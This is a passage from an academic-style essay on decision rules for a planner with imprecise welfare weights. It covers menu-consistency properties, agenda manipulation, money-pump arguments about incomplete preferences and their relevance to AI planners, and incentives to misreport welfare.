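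The models did this in between 6.3% and 55% of the dilemmas, which the researchers had selected because ethical theories disagree on them. The average rate was 30%, compared with 17% on a random sample from the full pool. The larger model had the lower rate in each of three model families. None of the eight models was among the strongest of 2026. The model with the lowest rate also chose to act in both versions 22.7% of the time, more often than any other model.

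Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as bias, but the inertia rule requires those answers if the two outcomes are unranked. To tell whether a model is biased or following the rule, one would have to check whether it also says "no" when one outcome is clearly better. One reason to suspect bias is that the models gave two "no" answers less often when asked to state a moral principle first. A model following the inertia rule on unranked outcomes would have had no reason to change its answers.

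An AI that applies the inertia rule separately to each of many decisions for the same people can also leave all of them worse off than they needed to be. Suppose that Ann and Ben face the choice among X, Y and Z three times, with Z in place each time, and that their welfare numbers add up across the choices. The AI keeps Z every time, which gives each of them 16.5 in total. Choosing X twice and Y once would have given each of them 18. No single change passes the test, but the three changes together are better for both people. An AI that compared whole policies with the default would make all three changes.

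## Does the choice stay consistent when the menu changes?

A system that repeatedly makes decisions for the same people rarely faces the same menu twice. Options expire, new ones arrive, and someone decides which to compare. These changes can lead to inconsistent choices, as in the earlier example where the regret rule picks X over Z but switches to Z once Y is available. Choice theorists have devised several tests for such reversals.

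### Four properties

Let C(A) be the set of options that a rule permits from menu A. The symbol ∈ means "is in", ⊆ means "is part of", and A ∪ B is the menu that contains everything in A and everything in B.

- **Contraction.** If a rule permits an option from a menu, it also permits it from any smaller menu that still contains it. If x ∈ C(A), B ⊆ A and x ∈ B, then x ∈ C(B).
- **Expansion.** If a rule permits an option from each of two menus, it permits it from the two combined. If x ∈ C(A) and x ∈ C(B), then x ∈ C(A ∪ B).
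- **Path independence.** Choosing from parts of a menu, and then among the survivors, gives the same result as choosing from the whole menu at once. C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B)).
- **Beta.** If a rule permits two options from the same menu, then on any larger menu it permits both or neither. If x, y ∈ C(B) and B ⊆ A, then x ∈ C(A) exactly when y ∈ C(A).

Sen labelled contraction alpha and expansion gamma, while beta is still known by its letter. Chernoff objected that the regret rule violates contraction. Path independence, which the economist Charles Plott introduced in 1973, is stronger than contraction. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009) explain in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* that it adds the requirement that deleting rejected options never makes another rejected option permissible.

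| Rule | Contraction | Expansion | Path independence | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| E-admissibility | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worst-case rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret rule | No | No | No | No |
| Levi's two steps (E-admissibility, then security) | No | No | No | No |

### Testing the rules

Maximality rejects an option only when some rival on the menu is better under every weighting. If a menu contains no such rival to an option, neither does any smaller menu drawn from it, so contraction holds. If neither of two menus contains such a rival, their union doesn't either, so expansion holds. For path independence, suppose an option is rejected in the first round of a finite menu. Some option that survives the round is better than it under every weighting, and is therefore also better than anything the rejected option would have ruled out. Rejecting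 the option early therefore doesn't change the final choice.

Maximality violates beta. It permits both X and Z when they are the only options. Adding (5.6, 5.6) rules out Z, because the new option is better than Z under every weighting, but X remains permissible.

Under E-admissibility, an option that is best at some weighting is still best at that weighting when the menu shrinks, so contraction holds. Path independence also holds, because if the menu is split into parts, the best options at any weighting are also best in their own parts and so remain available for the final choice. Expansion fails because the rule permits Z against X alone and against Y alone, but rejects it when all three are available. Beta also fails, because adding Y to a menu of X and Z rules out Z but not X.

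The worst-case rule scores each option without looking at the others, so it ranks them completely, and any rule that picks the top of a complete ranking has all four properties. It becomes inconsistent when chance is involved. The planner prefers Z to X. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether Ann and Ben get Y or the planner's pick, and the planner must pick before the toss. Picking Z gives them an expected (3.75, 7.75), whose lowest weighted sum is 5.08. Picking X gives them (5, 7), whose lowest weighted sum is 5.67. The planner therefore picks X, although the pick matters only if the coin rules out Y, and in that case the planner would rather have Z. Schervish and colleagues describe the same tradeoff, in which the rule's ranking does not depend on the menu but violates independence.

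The regret rule fails all four tests. The planner picks Z from X, Y and Z but rejects it when only X and Z are available, which breaks contraction and therefore path independence. The planner picks X over Z and ranks it equal to Y, but rejects X when all three are available, which breaks expansion. X and Y tie when they are the only options, but adding the option worth 12 to Ann and nothing to Ben leaves X as the only choice, which breaks beta.

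Levi's two steps do no better. They select Z from X and Z, and Z from Y and Z, but X from all three, so contraction and expansion both fail. Beta fails when Z is replaced with an equal distribution of 16/3, whose lowest sum equals X's. The planner may then choose either of the two, but only X once Y is added.

### One ranking or several

*Weak Pseudo-Rationalizability* (Stewart 2020) sets out two theorems by Sen that connect these properties to rankings. A rule has contraction and expansion exactly when there is a single ranking without cycles, possibly with gaps, such that the rule permits every option with nothing ranked above it. A rule has contraction and beta exactly when there is such a ranking that is also complete and transitive. Maximality therefore rests on one ranking with gaps, and the worst-case rule on one without gaps. De Bock's axiom of binariness, which singles out maximality,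 is contraction and expansion combined.

E-admissibility treats X, Y and Z alike in pairs but rejects Z when all three are available, and no single ranking can produce that pattern. In *Some aspects of the general theory of best option choice*, Aizerman and Malishevskii (1981) argued that a theory of choice has to go beyond comparing options in pairs. They proved that, for finite sets of options, a rule is path-independent exactly when there is a set of complete orderings, without ties, such that the rule permits an option if and only if at least one ordering puts it first on the menu.

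E-admissibility has this form because every weighting orders the options. As w rises from 1/3 to 2/3, the order changes from Y, Z, X to Y, X, Z, then to X, Y, Z and finally to X, Z, Y, so Z is never first. Maximality is also path-independent, so the theorem supplies orderings for it too, but at least one of them puts Z first, which no weighting does. Path independence therefore guarantees that a planner chooses as if consulting a set of complete orderings, but not that any of those orderings comes from adding up weighted welfare.

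A panel of two judges, with the rankings at the ends of W (Y, Z, X and X, Z, Y), is enough to reproduce every E-admissible choice from these three options. Reproducing the choices that maximality allows takes a third judge. Kopylov, in a talk summarised by UC Irvine (2019), showed how to construct the smallest panel that fits a record of choices. If that panel has k members, choices from menus of at most k + 1 options are enough to find it.

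Stewart generalises the theorem to judges whose rankings may have gaps and need not be transitive, as long as they contain no cycles. The rules based on such judges are exactly those that satisfy contraction and a weaker form of expansion: if an option is the only one permitted from one menu, and is also permitted from another, it is permitted from the two combined. E-admissibility satisfies this condition, which limits how badly it can violate expansion. Z could be excluded from the combined menu only because it was permitted alongside X on one menu and alongside Y on the other. The regret rule fails even the weaker condition, since X is the only option it permits from the menu of X and Z.

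The generalisation loses path independence. Suppose one official has judged P better than R and R better than Q, but has never compared P with Q. Another has judged P better than Q and Q better than R, but has never compared P with R. If a planner permits an option whenever at least one official has judged no available alternative better, only P is permissible from the three. If R drops out, the first official has judged nothing available better than Q, so Q becomes permissible too. This can happen when a planner pieces together separate pairwise verdicts, but not when all the comparisons come from weighted sums, because unanimity rankings are always transitive.

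*A Hyper-Relation Characterization of Weak Pseudo-Rationalizability* (Stewart 2020) compares whole menus with single options. This allows X and Y together to rule out Z even when neither does so alone, as can happen under E-admissibility.

### Does expansion favour maximality?

*How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (Bradley 2015) distinguishes rules that endorse every option they permit as equally good from rules that only reject options with a definite flaw. Bradley thinks Beta makes sense for endorsement on a single scale, but he doesn't count failing it against any rule. He borrows an example from Robert Sugden in which one racing car is faster and another is more manoeuvrable. The faster car wins when the two race alone, but the other wins when there are more cars on the track.

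Bradley thinks expansion is different. Someone who would take steak over fish, and steak over chicken, should be willing to take steak when all three are on the menu. He grants that maximality permits too much. If X were slightly better, at (8.2, 4.1), it would beat Z by 1.33 at one end of W and lose by only 0.03 at the other, yet maximality would still permit Z. But E-admissibility would also permit Z from that pair, since Z is best at w = 1/3. Bradley concludes that E-admissibility doesn't solve the problem of nearly beaten options and also violates expansion. He recommends treating maximality as a minimum requirement, so a planner should never choose an option it rejects but need not think well of every option it permits.

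Levi had accepted the violation sixteen years earlier. He argued that permitting an option commits the chooser only to the claim that it is best on one admissible view, not on all of them. This answers the steak example. A diner with a single ranking who puts steak above fish and above chicken must rank it first among the three. But the planner permits Z against X because of weights below 3/8, and against Y because of weights above 9/16. Expansion would combine these two permissions even though no single view supports both.

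Levi later gave a two-person version of the argument in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (Levi 2006). George and Tony have to act together on the Iraq War. George wants to stay the course, Tony wants to leave at once, and each ranks a phased withdrawal in the middle. Levi scores each man's favourite 1 and his least favourite 0, and calls the middle option "second worst" if both score it below one half. No compromise between their views can then make it best. If the two officials score their options this way, the one who is sure that w is 1/3 gives Z 0.08 and the one who is sure that it is 2/3 gives it 0.42, so Z is second worst.

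A middle option is best under some compromise exactly when its two scores add up to at least 1. Levi treats the one-half test as exact, but it fails for an equal distribution of 5.9, which would score 0.28 and 0.62. That distribution is not second worst, yet no weighting makes it best. Levi's objection to deciding by pairs still holds. A rule that permits both options in every unranked pair must give up expansion to treat an equal distribution of 5.5 differently from one of 6.2.

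Expansion also guarantees less when the planner can choose any lottery over the available options. Maximality then permits Z when the menu is X, Z and their lotteries, and when it is Y, Z and their lotteries, but rejects Z when all three options and their lotteries are available. This does not violate expansion, since the larger menu includes lotteries between X and Y that neither smaller menu contained. But under either rule, being permitted in both smaller menus does not guarantee that Z is permitted in the larger one.

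Voting theorists usually give up contraction instead. In *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions*, Brandt and Dong (2022) blame contraction mainly for impossibility results like Arrow's, while several majority rules satisfy expansion. One is the top cycle, which permits the smallest group of options whose members each beat every option outside it. If majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, the rule permits all three, but from a and b alone it permits only a, which violates contraction. The planner doesn't have the same reason to give up contraction, because W already specifies how people's gains and losses may be compared.

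### Are these demands of reason?

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". He argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims or values.

*Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) discusses his examples. A guest takes a pear from a tray with several pears and one apple, because it is rude to take the last fruit of its kind, but would take an apple if there were two. A woman would accept an invitation to coffee from a man she has just met, but would go home if he offered marijuana as an alternative. Both people violate contraction, but neither is unreasonable, because the guest applies a standard that refers to the menu itself and the woman learns something about the man from the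 menu.

The planner learns nothing about Ann's weight from the presence of Y, so only the guest's kind of reason could support the regret rule. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe an arbitrator, from a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, whose reasons are close to the planner's. The arbitrator settles a dispute by comparing how far each party falls short of the most they could have had. If the options then shrink so that one party's best possible outcome is no better than the settlement, that party no longer falls short, and the arbitrator shifts the settlement towards the other. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule makes the same kind of adjustment.

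One reply is to describe the options more fully. Brandt and Harrenstein suggest that a modest guest who avoids the largest slice of cake is choosing between pairs, each made up of a slice and what it leaves for others. Described this way, the guest's choices are consistent. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, instead make the test of rationality conditional on a norm that the chooser accepts. Bhattacharyya and colleagues develop a general form of redescription but deny that it refutes Sen, because we need to know what the chooser cares about before we can decide which descriptions to use. Redescription also goes too far if it always treats "Z when Y was possible" and "Z when Y was not possible" as different options, because then no option ever appears on two menus and contraction forbids nothing.

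If getting 5.5 bothers Ben more when he could have had 10, his welfare number for Z should be lower when Y is available, and the planner then faces a different option. If the numbers already include such feelings, a planner who still reverses the choice must hold that complaints matter beyond their effect on anybody's welfare. That is a coherent moral position, but the planner has to defend it openly, because it doesn't follow from any general theory of rational choice.

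### What an agenda-setter can do

Even if reason does not demand these properties, a planner may want them as protection, because other people often draw up the menu.

Without contraction, adding or removing an option that the planner would not choose can change the planner's choice. A minister who wants X, and knows that the planner minimises regret, can get it by withdrawing Y before the decision. Without path independence, the order in which options are compared can also change the choice. A minister who wants Z can put all three options forward together, while one who opposes Z can have it compared first with X or Y alone, since the regret rule eliminates Z in either case.

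A planner whose choice rule violates only expansion is much less exposed. To keep Z permissible under E-admissibility, the minister must keep X and Y off the same menu, perhaps by offering X or Z in spring and Y or Z in autumn. If the planner carries every permitted option forward to the next round, this plan fails because E-admissibility is path independent, and Z is rejected as soon as X and Y appear together. But a planner who must discard all but one option in each round loses this protection. The planner may keep Z over X, then Z over Y, and end up with an option that E-admissibility rejects from the full menu. Discarding options this way can also lead a planner who follows maximality into a loss.

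Giving up beta lets several options be permissible at once even if they are not equally good, so a minister can make a favoured outcome more likely by adding near copies of it to the menu. Suppose the planner draws lots among the E-admissible options, which gives X and Y a chance of 1/2 each. The minister adds a variant of X that gives Ann 8.3 and Ben 3.6. The variant is best for weights on Ann above 4/7, X is best between 1/2 and 4/7, and Y is best below 1/2. All three are now E-admissible, so the chance of an outcome that favours Ann rises to 2/3. Under a complete ranking, the variant and X could both be top only if they tied exactly. The remedy is to stop drawing lots among whatever the rule permits, since the number of permissible options is not evidence of their merits.

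### Widening the weight set

Whoever sets the limits of W also influences the choice. Under maximality and E-admissibility, widening W can only add options to the permitted set. An option that is best at some weighting is still best there after W widens, and if no rival beats an option at every weighting in the old set, none does in the wider set. Decadt and colleagues rely on this when several weight sets fit a record of past decisions, and use the largest because it rejects the fewest options. Each further decision on the record can then only shrink the permitted set.

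The worst-case and regret rules can replace one answer with another. The table applies each rule to X, Y and Z.

| Range of w | Maximality | E-admissibility | Worst-case rule | Regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.55 | X, Y | X, Y | X | X, Y |
| 0.38 to 0.62 | X, Y | X, Y | X | X, Y |
| 0.37 to 0.63 | X, Y, Z | X, Y | Z | Z |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | X, Y, Z | X, Y | Z | Z |

Under the worst-case rule, Ann loses 2.5 points and Ben gains 1.5 when each end of the range moves by 0.01, although X's score falls only from 5.52 to 5.48. Few planners could justify a limit of 0.37 over 0.38. The options that maximality permits change at the same point, but a planner who had already chosen X or Y would have no reason to withdraw the decision.

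The permitted set is stable in this way, but the planner still has to pick an option from it. Picking the maximal option whose lowest weighted sum is highest leads to the same choices as the worst-case rule, so the jump returns. Lotteries remove this particular jump. If they are available, the worst-case rule selects the lottery worth 6 to each person for any range that extends to both sides of 1/2, however wide. But if the lower end of the range rises even slightly above 1/2, the rule switches to X outright, and Ben's expected welfare drops from 6 to 4.

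## Can a planner with an incomplete ranking be led into a sure loss?

A planner who swaps one option for another, and then swaps again, can end up with an option that is worse for everybody than the original. Suppose Ann and Ben have Z, which gives each of them 5.5 points. Someone offers the planner X in exchange. X scores between 5.33 and 6.67, depending on the weighting, so X and Z are unranked and the planner may accept. The same person then offers 5.4 points each in exchange for X. These two options are also unranked, so the planner may accept again, leaving Ann and Ben each 0.1 points worse off than they were with Z. Maximality and E-admissibility permit both swaps.

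The loss can be much larger if the intermediate option is more unequal. An option that gives Ann 8.4 and Ben nothing scores between 2.8 and 5.6, depending on the weighting, so it is unranked against both Z and an option that gives each person 2.9. Two permitted swaps can therefore take each person from 5.5 to 2.9, and another two can nearly halve their welfare again.

### Permitted losses and forced ones

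Philosophers and economists call a scheme like this a money pump. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) retells the first published example, from 1955. A job candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000, because it pays much more. The candidate also prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate post, because each has more prestige for slightly less money. A dean who charges $20 for each change can lead the candidate back to the original offer with a loss of $60.

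The candidate's preferences require every one of these trades. The unanimity ranking contains no such cycle, so the planner's rule permits the loss but doesn't require it, and the planner can avoid it by declining either swap. Gustafsson accepts that a swindle works poorly when the loss is only permitted. The planner might stop after the first swap, and the swindler would then have given up X for Z.

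The regret rule can force a loss when there are more than two people. In the earlier three-person example, the planner picks A over B, B over C and C over A. If the planner starts with A and considers each offer separately, the rule requires swapping A for C, C for B and B for A, even if each swap takes 0.1 points from every person. The planner ends up back at A, with everyone 0.3 points worse off.

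### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson argues that a rational person's ranking must be complete. The argument starts from the principle that it is irrational to pay for something one could have kept for free, if one knew from the start which offers would come. Swapping Z for X and then X for (5.4, 5.4) is therefore an irrational sequence. Three further assumptions determine which swap is the mistake:

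- **Decomposition.** If a sequence of choices is irrational, then at least one choice in it is irrational, unless the person's beliefs or preferences are themselves at fault.
- **Separability.** Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still reach from that point.
- **Independence of later choices.** Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the person will in fact choose afterwards.

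The mistake must be the first swap. The second can't be one, because Z is gone by then and X and (5.4, 5.4) are unranked. By the last assumption, the first swap is a mistake even if the planner would then have kept X. Gustafsson derives a general rule of precaution that a planner should not give up an option for a later choice between a slightly worse version of it and something no better than that worse version.

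A planner who follows this rule keeps Z, so the original scheme fails. But the rule lets a longer scheme force a loss. The planner has Z and knows that up to four offers will come, each only if the planner has declined the ones before it.

| Offer | What Ann and Ben would get in place of Z |
|---|---|
| 1 | (5.4, 5.4) |
| 2 | (5.35, 5.35) |
| 3 | X, which is (8, 4) |
| 4 | (7.9, 3.9) |

Declining all four keeps Z. The planner reasons backwards from the last offer:

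1. At offer 4, Z and (7.9, 3.9) are unranked, so the planner might choose either.
2. At offer 3, declining might therefore lead to (7.9, 3.9), which is worse than X for both people, and it cannot lead to anything better than X. Precaution requires accepting X.
3. At offer 2, the choice is effectively between (5.35, 5.35) and X. These are unranked, so the planner might choose either.
4. At offer 1, declining might lead to (5.35, 5.35) and cannot lead to anything better than (5.4, 5.4). Precaution requires accepting (5.4, 5.4).

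The planner loses 0.1 points per person and would have lost nothing by declining every offer. Gustafsson adds that a swindler could threaten a long series of such schemes and demand a large upfront payment to go away.

This argument depends heavily on precaution, which is a stronger requirement than the unanimity ranking. Suppose the planner would choose Z at offer 4 with probability p. Declining offer 3 is then a lottery between Z and (7.9, 3.9), and X ranks above that lottery only if p is less than 3/8. For any higher p, the lottery has a higher weighted sum than X at w = 1/3, so the two are unranked. The planner also has no reason under W to accept offer 1 if declining it brings even a 4% chance of ending up with X. Gustafsson replies that the argument for precaution makes no assumptions about what the person expects to do later. A critic therefore has to reject one of the assumptions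 it does make.

### Looking ahead and keeping to a plan

Backward induction, which means reasoning backwards from the last choice, defeats the simplest money pumps, because someone who knows all the offers in advance can see where they lead and decline. Gustafsson responds with money pumps that also work on people who look ahead. Foresight helps a planner who uses a set of weightings less, because the planner can't predict which of two unranked options they would choose later.

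Another reply is resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended. The planner picks a whole plan at the start and carries it out. In the basic case, the possible plans end with Z, X or (5.4, 5.4), so the planner rules out (5.4, 5.4) and picks one of the other two. Gustafsson objects that having adopted a plan is no reason to follow it once the reasons for adopting it no longer hold. By the time the planner has X, the chance to keep Z is gone and no longer bears on the choice.

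Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed a milder version, in which people depart from their plan only if they prefer to. This rule never requires anyone to choose against the ranking. A planner who swapped Z for X and meant to keep X has no preference for (5.4, 5.4), and so keeps X. Gustafsson concedes that the argument for completeness would fail if rationality required people to follow this rule, but denies that rationality requires it. Suppose the planner in the longer scheme set out to keep Z and has reached offer 4. The only objection to (7.9, 3.9) was that X was better, and X is no longer available.

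### Never going below an option already turned down

AI safety researchers have often argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will act as if they had complete preferences, because otherwise they would pursue strategies worse than others available to them. Thornley (2023) replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows this. Money-pump arguments for completeness assume that the system does not follow the simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down.

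Under this policy, a planner who has swapped Z for X must decline (5.4, 5.4), which is worse than Z. The planner may still accept (5.6, 5.6), which is better than Z and unranked against X. In the longer scheme, the planner can safely decline the first offer, because the policy then requires declining (5.35, 5.35) at the second. A planner who also declines X must decline (7.9, 3.9), so the scheme can only end with X or Z.

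Thornley shows that the policy never requires a choice that goes against the planner's preferences, provided that those preferences are transitive and the planner looks ahead and knows all the offers. Suppose a planner gives up P for a later choice between Q and R. The policy could force such a choice only if it ruled out Q for being worse than P, leaving R, which is worse than Q. By transitivity, R would then also be worse than P, so a planner who looked ahead would have kept P.

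Unexpected events can break this guarantee. If the planner swaps Z for X, and X then unexpectedly becomes unavailable, the only options left may be (5.4, 5.4) and (5.3, 5.3). Both are worse than Z, so the policy rules out both. It needs an exception for these cases, such as choosing from the remaining options as if Z had never been available.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops a similar idea into a rule for plans. At each choice, the agent considers the plans that are still acceptable and drops any that was worse than another of them at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule and has a ranking without cycles never ends up with an outcome worse than another it could have reached. The result holds for agents that make a new plan at every step and for agents that use backward induction, which does not guarantee this on its own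 when preferences are incomplete. It also covers uncertain events, although for agents that replan, Petersen assumes that their plans do not affect the probabilities.

The rule could gradually fill the gaps in the ranking. Once the planner has given up Z for X, they act as if X were better than any equal distribution from 5.33 up to 5.5, although W leaves all of these unranked against X. Petersen argues that when the agent knows the possible choices in advance, the agent is only carrying out one of several acceptable plans. For choices the agent did not foresee, he proves that some sets of options stay unranked however many choices the agent makes.

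The drawback of these policies is that choices depend on history. Suppose that in one town the planner gave up Z for X last month, while in another town the people have always had X. Both planners now receive an offer of (5.4, 5.4). The first must decline and the second may accept, although the towns are otherwise identical.

The planner also has to decide which past options count. If the planner turned down an equal distribution of 7 in a richer year, it would make no sense to refuse X and Z forever because of that. The planner could count only the options it could have kept as part of the same decision, but a swindler could then wait until the planner treats the next offer as a new decision.

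### Two reforms that are better together

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) contains the best-known objection to choices that depend on history. Elga's target is the view that a rational person may hold a range of probabilities, such as 10% to 80% for rain. In his example, a person hears about two bets in advance and is then offered them in quick succession. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, and bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so Elga thinks rejecting both is plainly irrational. Yet each bet alone has a positive expected value under some of the probabilities and a negative one under others, so E-admissibility permits rejecting both.

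The planner faces the same problem with two reforms. Reform A takes 10 points from Ann and gives Ben 15, so its weighted sum is 15 − 25w, which is positive if w is below 0.6. Reform B gives Ann 15 points and takes 10 from Ben, so its sum is positive if w is above 0.4. Both 0.4 and 0.6 lie between 1/3 and 2/3, so each reform is unranked against doing nothing. The planner may therefore reject both, although together they would give Ann and Ben 5 points each.

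Isaac Levi accepted this consequence. As Elga reports, Levi saw no obligation to evaluate both bets with the same probability. Elga considers several ways of avoiding it, one of which is for the person's probabilities to narrow after each choice. Rejecting bet A would leave only the probabilities from 60% to 80%, and bet B is worth taking at all of these. Elga objects that rejecting a bet is not evidence about the weather. The objection also applies to a planner whose W represents ignorance of a true weight, since rejecting reform A is not evidence about whether Ann's weight is above 0.6. If W represents values that the planner has not yet settled, a decision could help settle them. But then a decision about a minor early reform could fix Ann's weight for every later decision.

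Elga also rejects rules that require a person to follow a plan or to avoid irrational sequences of choices. Suppose Sally cares only about money. In one case, she has rejected bet A and now considers bet B. In another, nobody offered her bet A. Bet B's possible gains and losses and her beliefs about rain are the same in both cases, so Elga concludes that the same choices must be rational in both. The same argument applies to the two towns.

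The argument is weaker for a planner than for Sally, who answers to nobody. If the planner rejects both reforms, Ann and Ben can each complain that they could have had 5 more points, and the complaint is valid under every admissible weighting. The complaints behind the regret rule are different, because some people would have preferred Y and others would not. A planner who owes the people affected an explanation therefore has a reason to care about what they could have had. But this reason supports only a ban on results that are worse for everyone, and doesn't require the planner to stick to the original plan in other respects.

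Other critics answer Elga by applying the worst-case rule with backward induction. A planner who has accepted reform A scores 5 by accepting B and −1.67 by rejecting it, so will accept B. A planner who has rejected A scores −1.67 by accepting B and 0 by rejecting it, so will reject B. Accepting A therefore leads to a score of 5 and rejecting it leads to 0, so the planner accepts both reforms. Elga (2012) concedes this point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* and credits it to Teddy Seidenfeld and to Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich.

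Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, explains why the same answer does not work for maximality and E-admissibility. These rules may permit either choice about the second bet, so a person can't work out in advance which one they will make. Mahtani also argues that anyone with imprecise probabilities will bet unpredictably, which threatens every answer that relies on foresight. This is a serious problem for people, but an automated planner that always applies the same rule and the same tie-break can predict its own choices.

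### A complete ranking can also lead to a loss

In the same note, Elga points out that the worst-case rule can require people to pay to avoid information, a result he credits to Seidenfeld. The rule ranks every pair of options, so completeness alone does not protect against losses.

Suppose Ann and Ben have Z, which gives each of them 5.5, and the planner can swap it for a lottery that gives X with probability 2/3 and Y with probability 1/3. The planner takes the lottery because it scores 6. Once the lottery is drawn, the score falls to 5.33 if the result is X and 4.67 if it is Y. In both cases, the planner now prefers to switch back to Z, even if doing so takes 0.1 points from each person. Ann and Ben end up with 5.4 each, when they could have kept 5.5. The worst-case rule requires this last swap, whereas maximality only permits it.

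A planner who looks ahead sees that taking the lottery would lead to 5.4 and keeps Z. But looking ahead creates a new problem if the planner already has the lottery. The planner then expects to swap the result for (5.4, 5.4) after the draw, which makes the lottery worth only 5.4. Giving up 0.5 points per person beforehand to have the later offer withdrawn would make it worth 5.5, so the planner does that. The planner could have kept the lottery without giving up any points by declining the offer.

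An ambiguity-averse person prefers a bet on an event with known odds to a bet on one with unknown odds, and still does when both bets are that the events won't happen. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, prove that for any such person there is some piece of news that would reverse one of their preferences whichever way it turned out. A swindler can then exploit the reversal, as in the lottery example.

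The proof's assumptions are modest. The person's preferences are complete and transitive before and after the news, and their tastes do not change. They know what choices are coming, and after learning something, they care only about outcomes that are still possible. Any penalty makes an option worse, but a small enough one does not reverse a preference. The main version of the proof also assumes that the person looks ahead, and another version covers people who don't. Neither assumes that people would choose rationally after making an irrational choice.

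Only part of the proof carries over to welfare weights. To show that a reversal must exist, Elga and Gustafsson imagine learning that the event with known odds happened if and only if the uncertain one did. When the "states" are people, the planner can't get such news, because the planner can't learn that Ben doesn't exist. But the lottery over X and Y produces a reversal without any news, and the rest of the proof then applies.

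The planner can avoid the reversal by using the ex post method, under which the lottery scores only 5.11 and the planner keeps Z. The other solution is to respect the result of the draw. In Mark Machina's version of Diamond's case, a mother tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat, and afterwards prefers to give it to the winner. Gustafsson denies that this example makes past possibilities relevant and, like Broome, treats unfairness as part of the outcome.

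If we describe the outcomes this way, the welfare numbers should include the harm of overturning the draw. The planner would then keep the lottery's result only if this harm were large enough. The harm to Ann would have to exceed 0.1 points for the planner to keep X, and the harm to Ben would have to exceed 1.1 points for the planner to keep Y.

### Comparing the rules

The table shows what happens if the planner considers each offer separately, without looking ahead or keeping a record of past options.

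| Rule | Z for X, then X for (5.4, 5.4) | Reforms A and B | Z for the lottery, then the result for (5.4, 5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality, E-admissibility | May lose 0.1 each | May miss a gain of 5 each | May lose 0.1 each |
| Worst-case rule | Keeps Z | Misses a gain of 5 each | Loses 0.1 each |
| Regret rule | Takes X and keeps it | Gains 5 each | Takes the lottery and keeps the result |
| Levi's two steps | Keeps Z | Misses a gain of 5 each | Loses 0.1 each |
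| Inertia rule | Keeps Z | Misses a gain of 5 each | Takes the lottery and keeps the result |

The regret rule avoids a loss here only because it compares pairs of options as if Ann and Ben had equal weight. With three people, the rule can force a loss, as in the cycle of A, B and C.

The planner does better in all these cases by listing every possible plan at the start, applying the rule once to the whole list, and carrying out the chosen plan. None of the rules then selects a plan when another is better under every weighting, unless the planner keeps the status quo because inertia cannot choose among several plans that improve on it. The worst-case rule accepts both reforms and keeps the result of the lottery. Maximality permits accepting either reform alone or both, but not rejecting both.

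Listing the plans is often impractical, since twenty yes-or-no decisions produce more than a million of them. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2011), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, give algorithms for working through decision trees under six rules, including maximality, E-admissibility and the worst-case rule. To carry out a plan found this way, the planner still needs to commit to it or keep a record of the options already turned down.

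### Who could exploit a planner, and who would pay?

A swindler would need to be able to provide X, take it back, and profit from the 0.1 points that Ann and Ben lose each time. Few people could do this to a ministry. A contractor who charges for every reorganisation of a benefits system comes closest, but could not rely on a planner who is permitted but not required to accept. If the planner tossed a coin at each offer in the basic case, both swaps would go through only a quarter of the time.

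Losses without a swindler are more likely. One minister replaces Z with X, and the next replaces X with a system almost identical to Z. Each minister can defend the decision under some admissible weighting, and maximality permits both decisions. But after two rounds of new forms, retraining and delay, everyone is worse off than if nothing had changed.

An AI system that makes many decisions quickly is more exposed to sure losses. If its rule is public or easy to test, someone can search for a profitable sequence of offers before making the first one. The policy of never choosing an option ranked below one already turned down fails if one copy of the system accepts the first swap and another copy, with no record of that swap, considers the second. The copies need to share a record of what each has given up.

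Ann and Ben bear the loss, so the planner may not notice it, whereas a gambler who keeps paying for the same contract sees their money run out. The unanimity ranking doesn't rule out either step. Ann and Ben, or an auditor acting for them, can detect the loss by comparing the result with the options the planner gave up along the way. They don't need to agree on Ann's weight, because a result that leaves both people worse off is worse under every weighting.

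The planner could also prevent these losses by adopting a single weighting, such as w = 1/2, but that weighting may be wrong. X and Y tie at w = 1/2, so the planner might choose X. If Ann's true weight is 1/3, X is 2 points worse than Y. An audit against past options protects Ann and Ben without requiring the planner to claim to know which weighting in W is correct.

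## Can people gain by misreporting their welfare?

So far the planner has known what X, Y and Z are worth to Ann and Ben. In practice the planner usually has to ask them, and both may have a reason to lie. Under the worst-case rule, honest reports lead to Z, which gives Ann 5.5. If she says Z is worth only 4 to her, Z's lowest weighted sum falls to 4.5, below X's 5.33 and Y's 4.67. The planner then chooses X, and Ann gets 8. Any report below 5.25 for Z has the same effect.

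Ben can do the same. If he says that Y is worth 13 to him instead of 10, Y's lowest sum rises to 5.67 and the planner chooses it. Ben then gets 10 instead of the 5.5 he would get by reporting honestly. People can also gain by misreporting under the regret rule. If Ann says that X is worth 9 to her, X's largest regret falls to 1.67, below Z's 1.83, and the planner chooses X.

A person can gain by understating the value of the option they prefer. When lotteries are available, the worst-case rule selects the one that gives X a probability of 2/3, which is worth 6 to each person. If Ann understates her welfare from X as 7, the planner raises the probability of X to 8/11 to compensate for her apparently lower welfare. Her true expected welfare rises to 6.36, and Ben's falls to 5.64.

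### When the rule permits several options

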